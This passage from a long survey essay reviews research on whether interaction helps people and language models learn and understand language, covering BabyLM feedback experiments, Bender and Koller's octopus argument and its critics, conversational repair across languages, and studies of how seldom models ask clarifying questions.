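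Across the nine types, davinci's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's (−0.04), while text-davinci-003's correlated strongly with it (0.86). The later model also did worse than davinci on the grammar where people do worst. After phrases like "the dog with the cats", davinci preferred the right verb 97 per cent of the time and text-davinci-003 only 28 per cent.

The high correlation is based on only nine types of sentence, and people did similarly well on most of them, so it depends largely on the two types in which a plural noun follows a singular subject. It also reflects only which types are harder, and would be the same whether people got the hardest type wrong one time in ten or three times in four. Guessing at random would be right half the time, so a model that is right 28 per cent of the time is strongly biased towards the wrong verb.

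The two models differed in more than human feedback. According to Rickard's *GPT Lineage*, OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a model that had already been trained to follow instructions and to write computer code. Either kind of training might have changed its grammar. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, was better designed in this respect because it included a version of davinci trained on instructions but not on human rankings. It also included two further language tasks.

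Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues themselves raise a more serious difficulty for the argument. They think feedback is unlikely to be why people make these mistakes. They suggest that the mistakes were already in the text davinci learned from, and that annotators unknowingly ranked answers containing them more highly. That would explain how the model came to resemble people, but not how people learn.

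Other evidence goes against the general claim that such training makes models more human-like. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared many models with a large collection of data on human behaviour. They found that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant consistently made models less like people, and the gap was wider in newer models. This training includes more than human rankings, and the behaviour they measured goes well beyond verb agreement, so both results could be right. But a conclusion about human learning shouldn't rest on one pair of models from 2020 and 2022.

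None of this measures understanding. A person who says "the dog with the cats are asleep" may know perfectly well which animal is asleep.

### Models that learn from as many words as a child

Large models are also poor stand-ins for children because they learn from far more words than a child hears. Meta's Llama 3 learned from 15.6 trillion words and pieces of words, whereas a child has heard roughly 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13. In the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words. The organisers supply a collection of speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories, simple encyclopedia articles and recorded conversations, and a model may go through it about ten times.

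In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, which Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. In this track the small model, the student, could also learn from a larger one, the teacher. The teacher could score the student's writing, correct it, or write new material in response, but researchers could not copy the teacher's internal values or probabilities into the student. Any words the teacher supplied counted towards the student's 100 million.

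Four teams submitted ten models to the track. The organisers scored each model on language tasks, such as grammar and answering questions, and on human-likeness, which included how well its word probabilities predicted people's reading times.

| Model | What it learned from | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only baseline (GPT-BERT) | Text | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |
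| Simple text-only baseline (GPT-2) | Text | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| Interaction baseline | Text and a teacher's corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| Winner of the interaction track | Text and a teacher's scores | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |

Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as training on text. The table supports this as practical advice, but GPT-BERT has a different design from the two interaction models and also learns by filling in hidden words. The simple baseline is a fairer comparison because it shares the interaction models' GPT-2 design. The winning interaction model scored one point lower than this baseline on language tasks and nearly four points higher on human-likeness, so feedback did little harm and may have helped slightly.

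Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 challenge would have no separate interaction track, because the track had received too few entries and none had outperformed the models in the main text track. Competitors in the ordinary tracks may now use feedback from a teacher model.

Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) trained the 2025 winner, described in *Once Upon a Time*, to tell stories. The student continued a fairy-tale opening about 331,000 times. The teacher gave each story between 0 and 3 points for readability, coherence and creativity, and the student also earned a bonus for length. The researchers tested the student before and after this training, which is the best way to see what the feedback added. Most of its results on the BabyLM tests hardly changed. It improved most at tracking which objects were in which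 box after a series of moves, from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent, a skill that may also help in keeping a story consistent.

Feedback improved the stories, judging by the teacher's marks. A student that had seen 90 million words of text and then had feedback earned higher marks than one that had seen 500 million words and had none. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that 1 million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of text. But the student had been trained to raise the marks of the same teacher that judged the final stories, so part of the gain may come from learning what that teacher marks highly. Feedback did little to improve the stories of a student that had seen only 20 million words. It learned to write longer stories, which earned it the bonus, but the teacher still gave them very low marks.

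### Grammar tests and dialogue tests

A student model might learn more from taking part in conversations than from storytelling. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a small model on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. They tested it on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs like "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep", where a model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. It did so 56 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing, while the interaction baseline scored 72 per cent. The baseline was trained on far more, and more varied, text, so this doesn't show that conversation is bad for learning grammar.

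The researchers also made a dialogue test. Each item gave the model something a caregiver had said and two replies, the child's real one and one taken from elsewhere. The model had to assign the real reply a higher probability. Their model scored 64 per cent and the baseline 58.

They then tried two kinds of further training. In one, they used 18,000 pairs of real and random replies to train the model to prefer the real ones. This raised its score on new pairs to 68 per cent. In the other, they trained it on scores for replies it wrote itself. They tried four ways of scoring, including similarity to a larger model's reply and the larger model's confidence in the smaller model's reply, and none improved the dialogue score. Neither kind of training improved grammar.

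The more successful method was less interactive, because the researchers prepared the pairs in advance and used none of the model's own words. Its success is unsurprising, since the model was tested on the same kind of choice it had practised. Training on scored replies was closer to conversation, but it was unstable and the researchers had not searched for the best settings, so a better version might do more. *CLASS-IT* (Capone, Bondielli and Lenci, 2025) likewise found no consistent gain on tests of grammar after training small models on telephone conversations and on questions with answers.

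One study with a teacher model did report better grammar. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) started with a small model, the student, that was very poor at conversation. When asked what it liked to do in summer, it replied "What's the matter?" and then talked about getting angry. They had the student continue telephone conversations, asked a larger model, the teacher, to write a better continuation each time, and trained the student to prefer the teacher's version to its own. The best student scored 75.7 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, compared with 70.5 per cent for the baseline model.

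However, a student set up to take in longer stretches of text scored only 55.6 per cent after the same training. The researchers don't report each setting's score before this training, so some of the five-point gain may be due to the settings. In a second experiment, the teacher's language became harder each round, but the student did just as well when the researchers reversed the order.

The students' grammar improved, but they were still poor at conversation. People who judged ten of their conversations with a teacher found most of them grammatical, with sentences that connected on the surface, but the conversations failed on appropriateness, coherence, conciseness and choice of words. A grammatical reply can still be inappropriate, as it would be if Ben answered "the blue bowl" with a remark about the weather.

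### What a caregiver's "huh?" can teach

Teacher models that mark stories or rewrite telephone calls don't much resemble parents, but *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) used records of how caregivers respond to children. Parents seldom correct grammar, but they may be more likely to say "huh?" after a garbled sentence than after a clear one. The researchers trained reward models to predict such reactions from what children said, then used the reward models to score sentences produced by small language models trained on speech to children.

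The most useful signal was whether a caregiver would reuse the child's sentence pattern, as when a child says "I eat" and her mother answers "Mommy eats too". Rewarding sentences likely to get this response raised the proportion of grammatical sentences the models produced by six to eight percentage points. Rewarding sentences unlikely to get a "huh?" raised it by three to five. Rewards for warm reactions, and for replies that stayed on the child's topic, lowered the proportion. The researchers suggest that parents often stay on topic by repeating a child's ungrammatical sentence in correct form, so a model rewarded for such replies may learn to make the same mistakes.

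None of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on sentence pairs like those in BLiMP. The tests could detect an improvement, since an artificial reward aimed directly at grammatical errors raised the scores. A model can make fewer mistakes by keeping to sentences it already handles well, without learning new grammar. Liu and colleagues leave open whether that happened here, because the sentence pairs cover few of the mistakes children typically make. Their study shows that caregivers' ordinary reactions carry information about grammar that a learner could use, even when the caregivers aren't trying to teach.

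### Grammar without a partner

Some of the small BabyLM models did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, and several of the small models had learned from text alone. This is good evidence that a learner can pick up much of English grammar without anyone responding to it. Interaction is therefore not an enabling condition for every learner's grammar. This agrees with the evidence from children who learn an additional language from screens. Interaction may still be an enabling condition for a child's first language, since a child can't go through everything she has heard ten times over, as a model can with its training text.

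The text-only models were also trained partly on other people's interactions, since more than half the words in the BabyLM collection come from recorded speech or film subtitles. An individualist can accept this, because it concerns where the evidence came from, not what the learner did with it.

Feedback has changed what models write, sometimes for the better, and has made people like their answers more. Researchers have yet to show that it reliably gives small models a broader knowledge of grammar than text does. But their experiments are a weak test of what conversation could add, because the teachers mostly didn't need to learn anything from the student. Padovani and colleagues describe one exception, a 2025 study by Stöpler and colleagues in which one model summarised a passage and a second had to answer a question using only the summary. The first model earned a reward when the answer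 was right. This changed how it wrote but did not improve its scores on language tests, which weren't designed to measure how well it communicated its meaning.

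## The octopus that listens to two people: arguments about models trained on text

Small models can learn much of English grammar from text alone. But in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) used a story about an octopus to argue that no amount of text could teach a model what the text means. Researchers still disagree about this argument, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write.

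### An octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. They find telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind and use them to exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and good at spotting statistical patterns, but it knows no English and can't see either island. After listening for a long time, it can predict very accurately how B will reply to A. It may also notice that certain words turn up in similar places and treat them as interchangeable.

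Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable, and starts answering A in B's place. At first A notices nothing, because most of the messages are small talk and a reply only has to fit what came before. Later, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks for suggestions. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B often answered with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends the same reply, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller think that O would have nothing useful to say, and that A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

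O stands for a language model, and the messages on the cable stand for its training text.

### Form, meaning and intent

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with the words, such as telling somebody something, getting them to do something, or being sociable. It concerns something outside language, even if only an imaginary world. They define meaning as a relation between form and intent, M ⊆ E × I, which is a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone could use e to convey. Understanding is the process of finding i given e.

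They also distinguish a speaker's intent from conventional meaning, which stays the same whoever is speaking. "The blue bowl" has the same conventional meaning in every kitchen, but Ana used it to ask for the bowl with the chipped rim. A listener works out the intent from the conventional meaning and what he knows about the speaker and the situation.

The argument is that a model trained only on text can't learn which expressions go with which intents or things in the world, because its training data contains only the expressions. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more expressions.

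This definition of understanding fits individualism better than interactionism. Bender and Koller stress that listeners take an active part in communication, but in their account the listener retrieves an intent the speaker already has. Their account doesn't cover the version of the kitchen story in which Ana had no particular bowl in mind.

### Listening or taking part

The octopus, O, first overhears a conversation and then takes part in one. The argument depends on the first stage. By the time O cuts the cable, it has already failed to learn what the words mean, and its conversation with A only exposes the failure. In the first stage, O is like Clara listening from behind her newspaper, except that Clara can see the bowls.

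We can change the story to find out what O is missing. Suppose that O has a periscope and watches the islands while it listens. Bender and Koller accept that a learner might acquire some meaning from text combined with photographs or other evidence of what the text is about, so this octopus might come to understand English without ever talking to anyone. Now suppose that O has no periscope but chats with A for ten years. A would sometimes tell O that it had misunderstood, and Bender and Koller suggest that signs of whether communication has succeeded could also teach a model something about meaning. Their story ends before O has a chance to learn from A's replies.

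So O lacks evidence of what people use the words for. Either conversation or a view of the beach can supply it. On this account, interaction is a contextual factor in learning what words mean, and the argument does not support the claim that interaction is part of understanding. Davidson would also require communication, since on his view a creature that had watched the islands but never communicated would have no thoughts about coconuts.

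The tangram experiments provide a rough human comparison. People who had heard the descriptions without seeing the figures did no better afterwards than people who had been out of the room. The listeners already knew English, but they could not connect the descriptions with the figures.

Bender and Koller also cite research on children to argue that they won't pick up a language from television or radio. Their evidence is Kuhl's Mandarin experiments and a 1976 study's remark that Dutch children watched German programmes without learning German. The autistic children who learned English from screens are evidence against this as a general rule. But a cartoon shows what its characters are talking about, so these children were never in the octopus's position. Experiments on joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it, support the argument better. Toddlers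 of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was attending to an object with them, but not from someone speaking from behind a screen. This suggests that toddlers need evidence of what a speaker is talking about, but it doesn't show that every learner must get that evidence in the same way.

### Bears, sums and computer programs

The octopus has a famous predecessor in a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. Searle assumed that the man's answers would be as good as a Chinese speaker's, and argued that he would still not understand any Chinese. Bender and Koller made the riskier claim that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

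Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Its output began, "You're not going to get away with this!" With a longer prompt, it produced advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In five attempts at completing "Three plus five equals", it never produced "eight". Bender and Koller argued that the sum was beyond any pure language model. They also argued that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub could not work out what a program would output, and that a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs could not count the jumping dogs in a picture.

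Most of these have failed as predictions about what language models could do. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in the same year, learned only by predicting text and could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Today's models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, suggest improvements to a catapult, work out what a short program will output, and answer questions about photographs. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the argument to apply to GPT-4 as well as GPT-2. Guerzhoy also takes it to imply that complicated questions would inevitably expose such a model's shallow understanding, though the questions in the original story no longer do.

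Some of these successes don't contradict Bender and Koller's thesis, because it concerns models trained only on form. Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with words, which Bender and Koller allowed might teach them some meaning. Developers also train most current models with human feedback. GPT-3's success with sums is harder to reconcile with the thesis, since GPT-3 was trained with neither pictures nor feedback.

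The Java example also shows a weakness in the argument. Bender and Koller admit that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. They reply that a model could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. But a model that learns by prediction will sometimes have to predict the number after "the sum of 2 and 3 should equal", and it will do better if it can add, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is. Text about the world may work similarly, because it includes accounts of what happened when people met bears.

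Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, made much the same objection. They imagined that the octopus had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable and learned from twenty years of the world's web traffic. They suggested that it might then give a reasonable answer about the bear, as later models have done, but agreed that it still couldn't recognise a bear if it saw one.

It is less clear what success should prove. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding, but anyone could say the same about any other task once a model had mastered it. *On Degrees of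 Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) asks whether the octopus story should serve as a test of understanding. Current models pass the version that Bender and Koller published, and anyone who dismisses that result because the story is not a valid test must also dismiss GPT-2's failure as evidence.

The claim that text in principle can't teach meaning depends mainly on the definition of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the argument convincing on some standard definitions but not on others. It also criticises researchers who cite the argument as if it identified a fault in particular models that a better training technique could fix. Test results can't refute the definition, but they can bear on the argument's other premise, that text doesn't contain enough evidence about what lies outside it. So far they have made that premise look weaker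 than it did in 2020.

### Different things to understand

The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, which is the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that whether models understand depends on which of these we count as meaning. If meaning is only reference, there is a serious objection to saying that the octopus understands, but if it includes sense, a model's internal representations arguably carry some of it.

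Even reference may not require direct contact with things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the octopus story is strongest if only causal or informational links to the world can make a representation be about something. A model's representations might instead be about things because the relations among them match the relations among those things, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence for this kind of match. Language models and vision models both represent what they process as long lists of numbers. Researchers can map a language model's lists for words onto a vision model's lists for pictures accurately enough to find the right picture from the word.

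This bears on Bender and Koller's claim that O could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. If the relations O learned from text resemble those among things it could see, O may have much of what it needs to do so. But somebody has to match the two sets of relations. If researchers do this using words and pictures they already know belong together, they supply part of the missing connection themselves.

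Sahlgren and Carlsson think the whole dispute rests on what they call the singleton fallacy, the assumption that language, meaning and understanding are each one uniform thing. Suppose someone carrying a heavy box comes towards you and calls out "door!" You might understand the word well enough to use it in a sentence or to point at a door. You might also see that the person wants help. Or you might see this but take the box instead of opening the door, which helps them even though it isn't what they asked for. A model trained on text has structural understanding, which is an understanding of how words go together, and they see no reason not to count this as real understanding.

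They add that if understanding just meant recognising intents, a simple restaurant-booking program would understand more than a model that does well on reading comprehension, because developers give booking programs a list of intents to recognise. This is a little unfair to Bender and Koller, who wanted a listener to work out intents in general, not choose from a short list. But the distinction between kinds of understanding is useful for testing. A model that can explain what a door is may still fail to work out why someone is shouting about one, and only a test of recognising intents would reveal this.

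The argument depends on the premise that structural knowledge should be called understanding. Test results can show which abilities a model has, but not whether those abilities should be called understanding. Sahlgren and Carlsson put the burden of proof on their opponents, asking them to name a use of language that requires "real" understanding.

### A living body with something to lose

Bender and Koller argue that text leaves out what language is about. Enactivists make the more radical objection that text leaves out most of language itself, because language is an activity that people take part in. On this view, even a very large collection of text contains only what the activity has produced, not the activity itself.

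On their view, taking part in language requires a body, participation and precariousness. People's bodies give them shared needs and experiences, which they can rely on when words fail. Participation means working out meanings with other people, and every remark is incomplete until somebody takes it up, extends it or deflects it. Precariousness means having something at stake. A living body has to keep acting to stay alive, and a speaker can lose face, friends or a job, whereas a model has nothing to lose. The simplest real example of language would then be closer to a parent playing with a baby who can't yet talk than to a program that writes grammatical sentences.

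The critics' best example is algospeak, the coded speech people use to get past automatic moderation on social media. People write "unalive" for "dead", "accountants" for sex workers, and "leg booty" for LGBT+. They invent these words because they urgently want to discuss subjects that the filters block. Other people work out what the words mean because they know the subject, the community and the filter. The critics concede that a model might swap words if prompted, but doubt that it would do so unprompted to continue a conversation that mattered to it. They suggest that if models were under any such pressure, we would already see them steering conversations towards what they "wanted" to discuss.

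Researchers could test part of this by giving two models a task that requires them to communicate, blocking the obvious words, and seeing whether the models invent substitutes that each can interpret. Success would show that devising a code doesn't require a living body. But it wouldn't persuade an enactivist who holds that the models had no stake in the task, since the critics say that no pattern of fluent text could be evidence of a true linguistic agent. Their argument depends on the premise that only a being with something to lose can use language, however well a model performs.

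If the critics are right, interactionism is true of language generally, because understanding language *is* taking part in it. But Clara understood Ana's request without taking part, and it made no difference to her which bowl Ben fetched. An enactivist can answer that Clara is a living person who takes part in other conversations. That explains why she differs from a model, but it doesn't show that Ben's question was part of his understanding. People may have more at stake in some conversations than in others, but someone with little at stake, such as a bored clerk, can still understand a question.

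### Bats, borrowed names and inferences

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita said something false, although her words are true on the interpretation everyone else would naturally choose. Her intention therefore helps determine what she said. On this view, a model that produced the same sentence would have no such intention, so it would not have said anything.

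Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model can't have even an unconscious intention of this kind, partly because it turns "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever sort of bat the text is about. That is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that current models then repeatedly adjust each word's numbers according to the words around it, so "bat" near "cave" ends up with different numbers from "bat" near "wicket". This doesn't show that the model intends anything. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an unconscious intention as a connection between an internal representation and what someone says, and researchers can look for such connections inside a model. What they find could bear on the claim that models lack intentions, but not on the claim that meaning requires them.

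Grindrod rejects that requirement. He adapts an account of names by the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. People who met Aristotle were producers, since they could add to what others knew about him. Everyone alive today is a consumer who relies on information passed on by others, but we still refer to Aristotle when we use his name. Grindrod thinks that models are consumers too, though unlike people, they depend on others for every word they use.

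Evans thought that a speaker must intend to join a particular naming practice, partly because this intention would settle which of two people with the same name she means. Grindrod suggests that later conversation might settle this instead. That idea should interest interactionists, because it would let Ben's question and Ana's answer help determine what "the blue bowl" had referred to. However, it concerns what Ana's words meant and doesn't yet explain what Ben's understanding consisted in.

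Other philosophers explain meaning by how people use words. Bender and Koller reply that Wittgenstein's slogan "meaning is use" refers to what people do with language in the world, not to where words appear in a body of text. Grindrod makes the same point about Wittgenstein, although he is more favourable to models.

Inferentialism, which the American philosopher Robert Brandom developed, gives models a better chance. On this theory, a claim's meaning depends on what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. "The cat is on the mat" implies that something is on the mat, and rules out that the cat is in the garden. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues that models already handle such relations well enough to play a role in reasoning. Anyone who accepts this standard of meaning can test models by asking what follows from a claim, then changing the claim slightly and asking again.

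But Fenoglio uses Brandom to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. For Brandom, making a claim also means taking on a commitment. A model can produce the right inferences without taking on any commitment, much as, in Fenoglio's view, a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition. Inferentialism therefore favours models if correct inference is enough for meaning, but counts against them if a speaker must also be answerable for what she infers. A test can measure whether a model infers correctly, but not whether it is answerable for its inferences.

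### Whether a chat counts as taking part

In Leighton's example, a user asks a model what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and gives him the information he wanted, describing a replica of the tower with a cowboy hat on top. Leighton counts this as real participation in language, because the model's output responded to the user's correction and repaired a misunderstanding.

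He argues that participation doesn't require the elaborate intentions that some theories of meaning demand. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates well without intending anyone to recognise her intention. A passer-by can learn that it is raining from a note scribbled absent-mindedly. The note example is in tension with the bat example, since the reader learns something whatever the writer had in mind. Perhaps we care more about the speaker when asking whether she was right, and more about the reader when asking how the words can be useful.

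Leighton does set a limit. He calls models norm-sensitive, meaning that their output adjusts to the standards of a conversation, but not norm-responsible, because they don't recognise their claims as their own or answer for them. His evidence is that a model may accept a correction and then repeat the mistake in a new conversation. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because someone with severe amnesia might also repeat a mistake the next day, and we wouldn't conclude that she had only seemed to take part in the first conversation. Leighton would answer that memory isn't the issue, since a model could look up its earlier claims without treating them as commitments. But he also says that better training won't make models norm-responsible, so it is hard to see what behaviour would persuade him that a model had treated a claim as its own.

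Fenoglio accepts that models take part in communication in a weaker sense. He borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that a message becomes communication only when the receiver interprets it. On this view, the user gives a model's output its meaning and its standing as a claim. Output that nobody reads has no standing, but output that a reader considers and rejects still counts as a move. Fenoglio extends this to conventions that emerge between interacting models, which he thinks become norms only if people adopt them at some stage.

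Bender and Koller similarly say of the catapult that when A accepts "Cool idea, great job!" as praise, she alone makes sense of it. That is plausible for an empty compliment, but much less so if O tells her to lash a sharp stone to the longest stick and this saves her life. A still has to interpret the words, but they contain a solution that she didn't have. Fenoglio can say that the solution became a reason for acting only when A adopted it, but its quality didn't depend on her.

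Leighton and Fenoglio largely agree about what happens in a chat, but they disagree about whether contributing to a conversation is enough to take part in it or whether a participant must also be answerable for what it contributes. The weaker standard, contribution alone, seems more relevant to understanding. A two-year-old who fetches the bowl with the chipped rim when Ana asks for it has understood the request, although nobody would hold the child to a promise. Someone may need to be answerable to make a promise or a serious assertion, but not to understand one.

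A chat is therefore an exchange in the plain sense, but the model may not understand its side of it. The user may benefit either way. Someone puzzled by a passage in *Middlemarch* can ask a model about it, say that the explanation didn't help, and get another. If the user then understands the passage, being able to ask was a contextual factor in understanding it. An interactionist who thinks the model understands nothing has to accept that a person can gain this benefit of conversation without sharing an understanding with anyone.

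## Asking for clarification, in people and in models

Ben's "Which one?" is an example of repair, which is how people point out and fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared how listeners ask for repair in twelve languages from five continents, including Dutch, Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They filmed families and friends talking casually, often while eating or cooking, and searched 48.5 hours of recordings for every case in which a listener signalled a problem for the speaker to fix. They found 2,053, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

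### "Huh?", "Who?" and "She had a boy?"

In every language, nearly all the requests took one of three forms. Suppose a friend tells you that Sibbie's sister has had a baby boy. If you say "Huh?", she learns only that something went wrong, and will probably repeat the whole sentence. If you say "Who?", she can tell that you caught the rest, and only has to answer "Sibbie's sister". If you say "She had a boy?", you are offering an interpretation, and she can just say "Yeah".

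The researchers concluded that people choose the most specific of these forms they can, even though "Huh?" is the easiest for the listener because it leaves most of the work to the speaker. In ordinary conditions, about 39 per cent of requests were of the "Huh?" type. This rose to 78 per cent when there was noise and 76 per cent when the listener was busy with something else, as we would expect if people say "Huh?" mainly when they have missed too much to ask anything more specific. People who had to ask again after a "Huh?" also tended to become more specific. But we can't tell from the recordings what a listener could have asked, and 39 per cent is a high share for conversations without obvious interference.

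Specific questions save effort overall. Together, the question and its answer were on average about as long as the remark they repaired. If Ben had said "Huh?" in the kitchen, he would probably have heard only "the blue bowl" again, which he had already heard clearly.

### Does repair presuppose understanding?

*Interactive repair and the foundations of language* (Dingemanse and Enfield, 2024) connects repair with two basic properties of language. One is reflexivity, the ability to use language to talk about language. A person who asks "Who?" is using language to ask about a remark, and according to the 2015 study, no other animal communication system seems to have anything like this. The other is accountability, the use of language to hold one another to social norms. Someone who has just announced a birth is expected to answer "Who?", and ignoring the question would be rude. Repair is also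 always available as a fallback. Ana can say "the blue bowl" without first checking the shelf for other blue bowls, because Ben can ask if he can't tell which one she means.

In their 2023 article, Dingemanse and colleagues used repair to support a wider proposal, that cognitive scientists should start from people interacting rather than from the single mind. Repair happens every few turns, which they think is far too often for it to be just a remedy for breakdowns. They describe it as spreading the work of interpretation over several turns and more than one mind, and cite computer models in which a listener who can ask needs much less computation than one who has to infer everything the speaker might mean. They apply their proposal even to reasoning, citing work which suggests that people reason mainly to argue with one another. They say they don't know whether any part of cognition can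 be fully understood by studying single minds, and they want the burden of evidence shifted to those who think it can.

An individualist can reply that repair fixes a failure of understanding, so understanding must be something other than repair. The three forms support this. A listener who asks "Who?" has already understood that somebody had a baby and knows which part she missed, and one who asks "She had a boy?" has reached an interpretation and wants it confirmed.

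How often people repair their conversations doesn't tell us whether repair is part of understanding or only supports it. Cyclists make small corrections all the time and delivery drivers stop for fuel all the time, but only the corrections are part of the activity itself. Most remarks also pass without any repair. Interactionists can say that the chance to ask affects those remarks too, since it lets speakers be brief, but this makes the chance to ask a contextual factor or an enabling condition rather than part of understanding.

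The interactionists' case is stronger in the version of the kitchen story where Ana had no particular bowl in mind, because then there was no failure of understanding for Ben's question to repair. Nobody knows how common such cases are. A recording of Ana saying "the one with the chipped rim" would be the same whether she had chosen the bowl a minute earlier or only when he asked. Reversing the burden of evidence might change what psychologists choose to study, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to believe the constitutive claim.

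### How often models ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three kinds of remark that help people check or show that they understand each other: clarifying questions, which check what somebody meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more about what they said; and acknowledgements, such as "I see". The researchers used written conversations between people, in which one person was teaching English, giving emotional support or asking for a charity donation. At each of that person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message instead.

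In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?", which offers an interpretation, as "She had a boy?" does. GPT-3.5 congratulated the student and remarked on the responsibility.

| Share of turns | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: follow-up questions | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Emotional support: acknowledgements | 12.9% | 1.1% |
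| Emotional support: clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0% |
| English lessons: follow-up questions | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| English lessons: acknowledgements | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| English lessons: clarifying questions | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Across all the conversations, the model's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely to contain one of these acts. But people rarely asked clarifying questions either, so a model that never asks may still respond appropriately most of the time.

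Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied records of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users asked for or gave clarification in about 6 per cent of their turns and the models in 2 per cent. Users also asked roughly sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the models did. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns.

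Users and assistants have different jobs, so this comparison counts less against the models than it first appears to. The researchers also examined conversations in which a person played the assistant, and those people clarified in 2 per cent of their turns, the same rate as the models. But users corrected a misunderstanding in about 18 per cent of their turns with a model and only 3 per cent with a human assistant. The tasks differed, so the models may have had harder requests, but the figures suggest that they asked for clarification too rarely for the requests they got.

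Early trouble also predicted later trouble. In the ChatGPT records, the chance that a user's first turn would contain a correction, a rewording or some other sign of trouble was 12 per cent. After one such turn, the chance of another in the next turn was 30 per cent. In the Bing records, it rose from 8 to 32 per cent. One misunderstanding may lead to the next, since everything the model writes becomes part of what it responds to later. The pattern may also arise because some requests are harder than others. Someone who wants a thing the model can't do will go on correcting it, even if the first misunderstanding didn't cause the later ones.

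### Speech with the crucial word removed

A listener has to notice a problem before she can ask about it. *Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models that take spoken input would notice that a crucial word was missing. In one recording, a woman says she likes pasta and asks a man what he likes, and he answers that he likes steak the most. The researchers covered "steak" with noise and asked the models for the man's favourite food. A model earned a full point for saying what was missing and asking for it, half a point for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and nothing for anything else.

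On a set of short conversations, Gemini 2.5 answered 99.5 per cent of the questions correctly when the recordings contained the answer, and scored 63 out of 100 when the word needed to answer was missing. GPT-4o scored 92 with the word and 25 without it. On a second set of longer, less clear recordings, Gemini scored 66 with the word and 11 without it. A model that always said "I don't know" would have scored 50 on the recordings with a word missing, so Gemini's score of 11 means that at least 78 per cent of the time it neither asked for clarification nor declined to answer.

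The models did well with the steak recording. In another recording, noise covered "Boston" in "Boston is my favourite city", and all the models whose answers Huang and colleagues show named some other city. Most models did better when the noise covered more of the sentence. So part of the problem was that they had not detected the gap, and a model has no basis for asking about a gap it hasn't detected.

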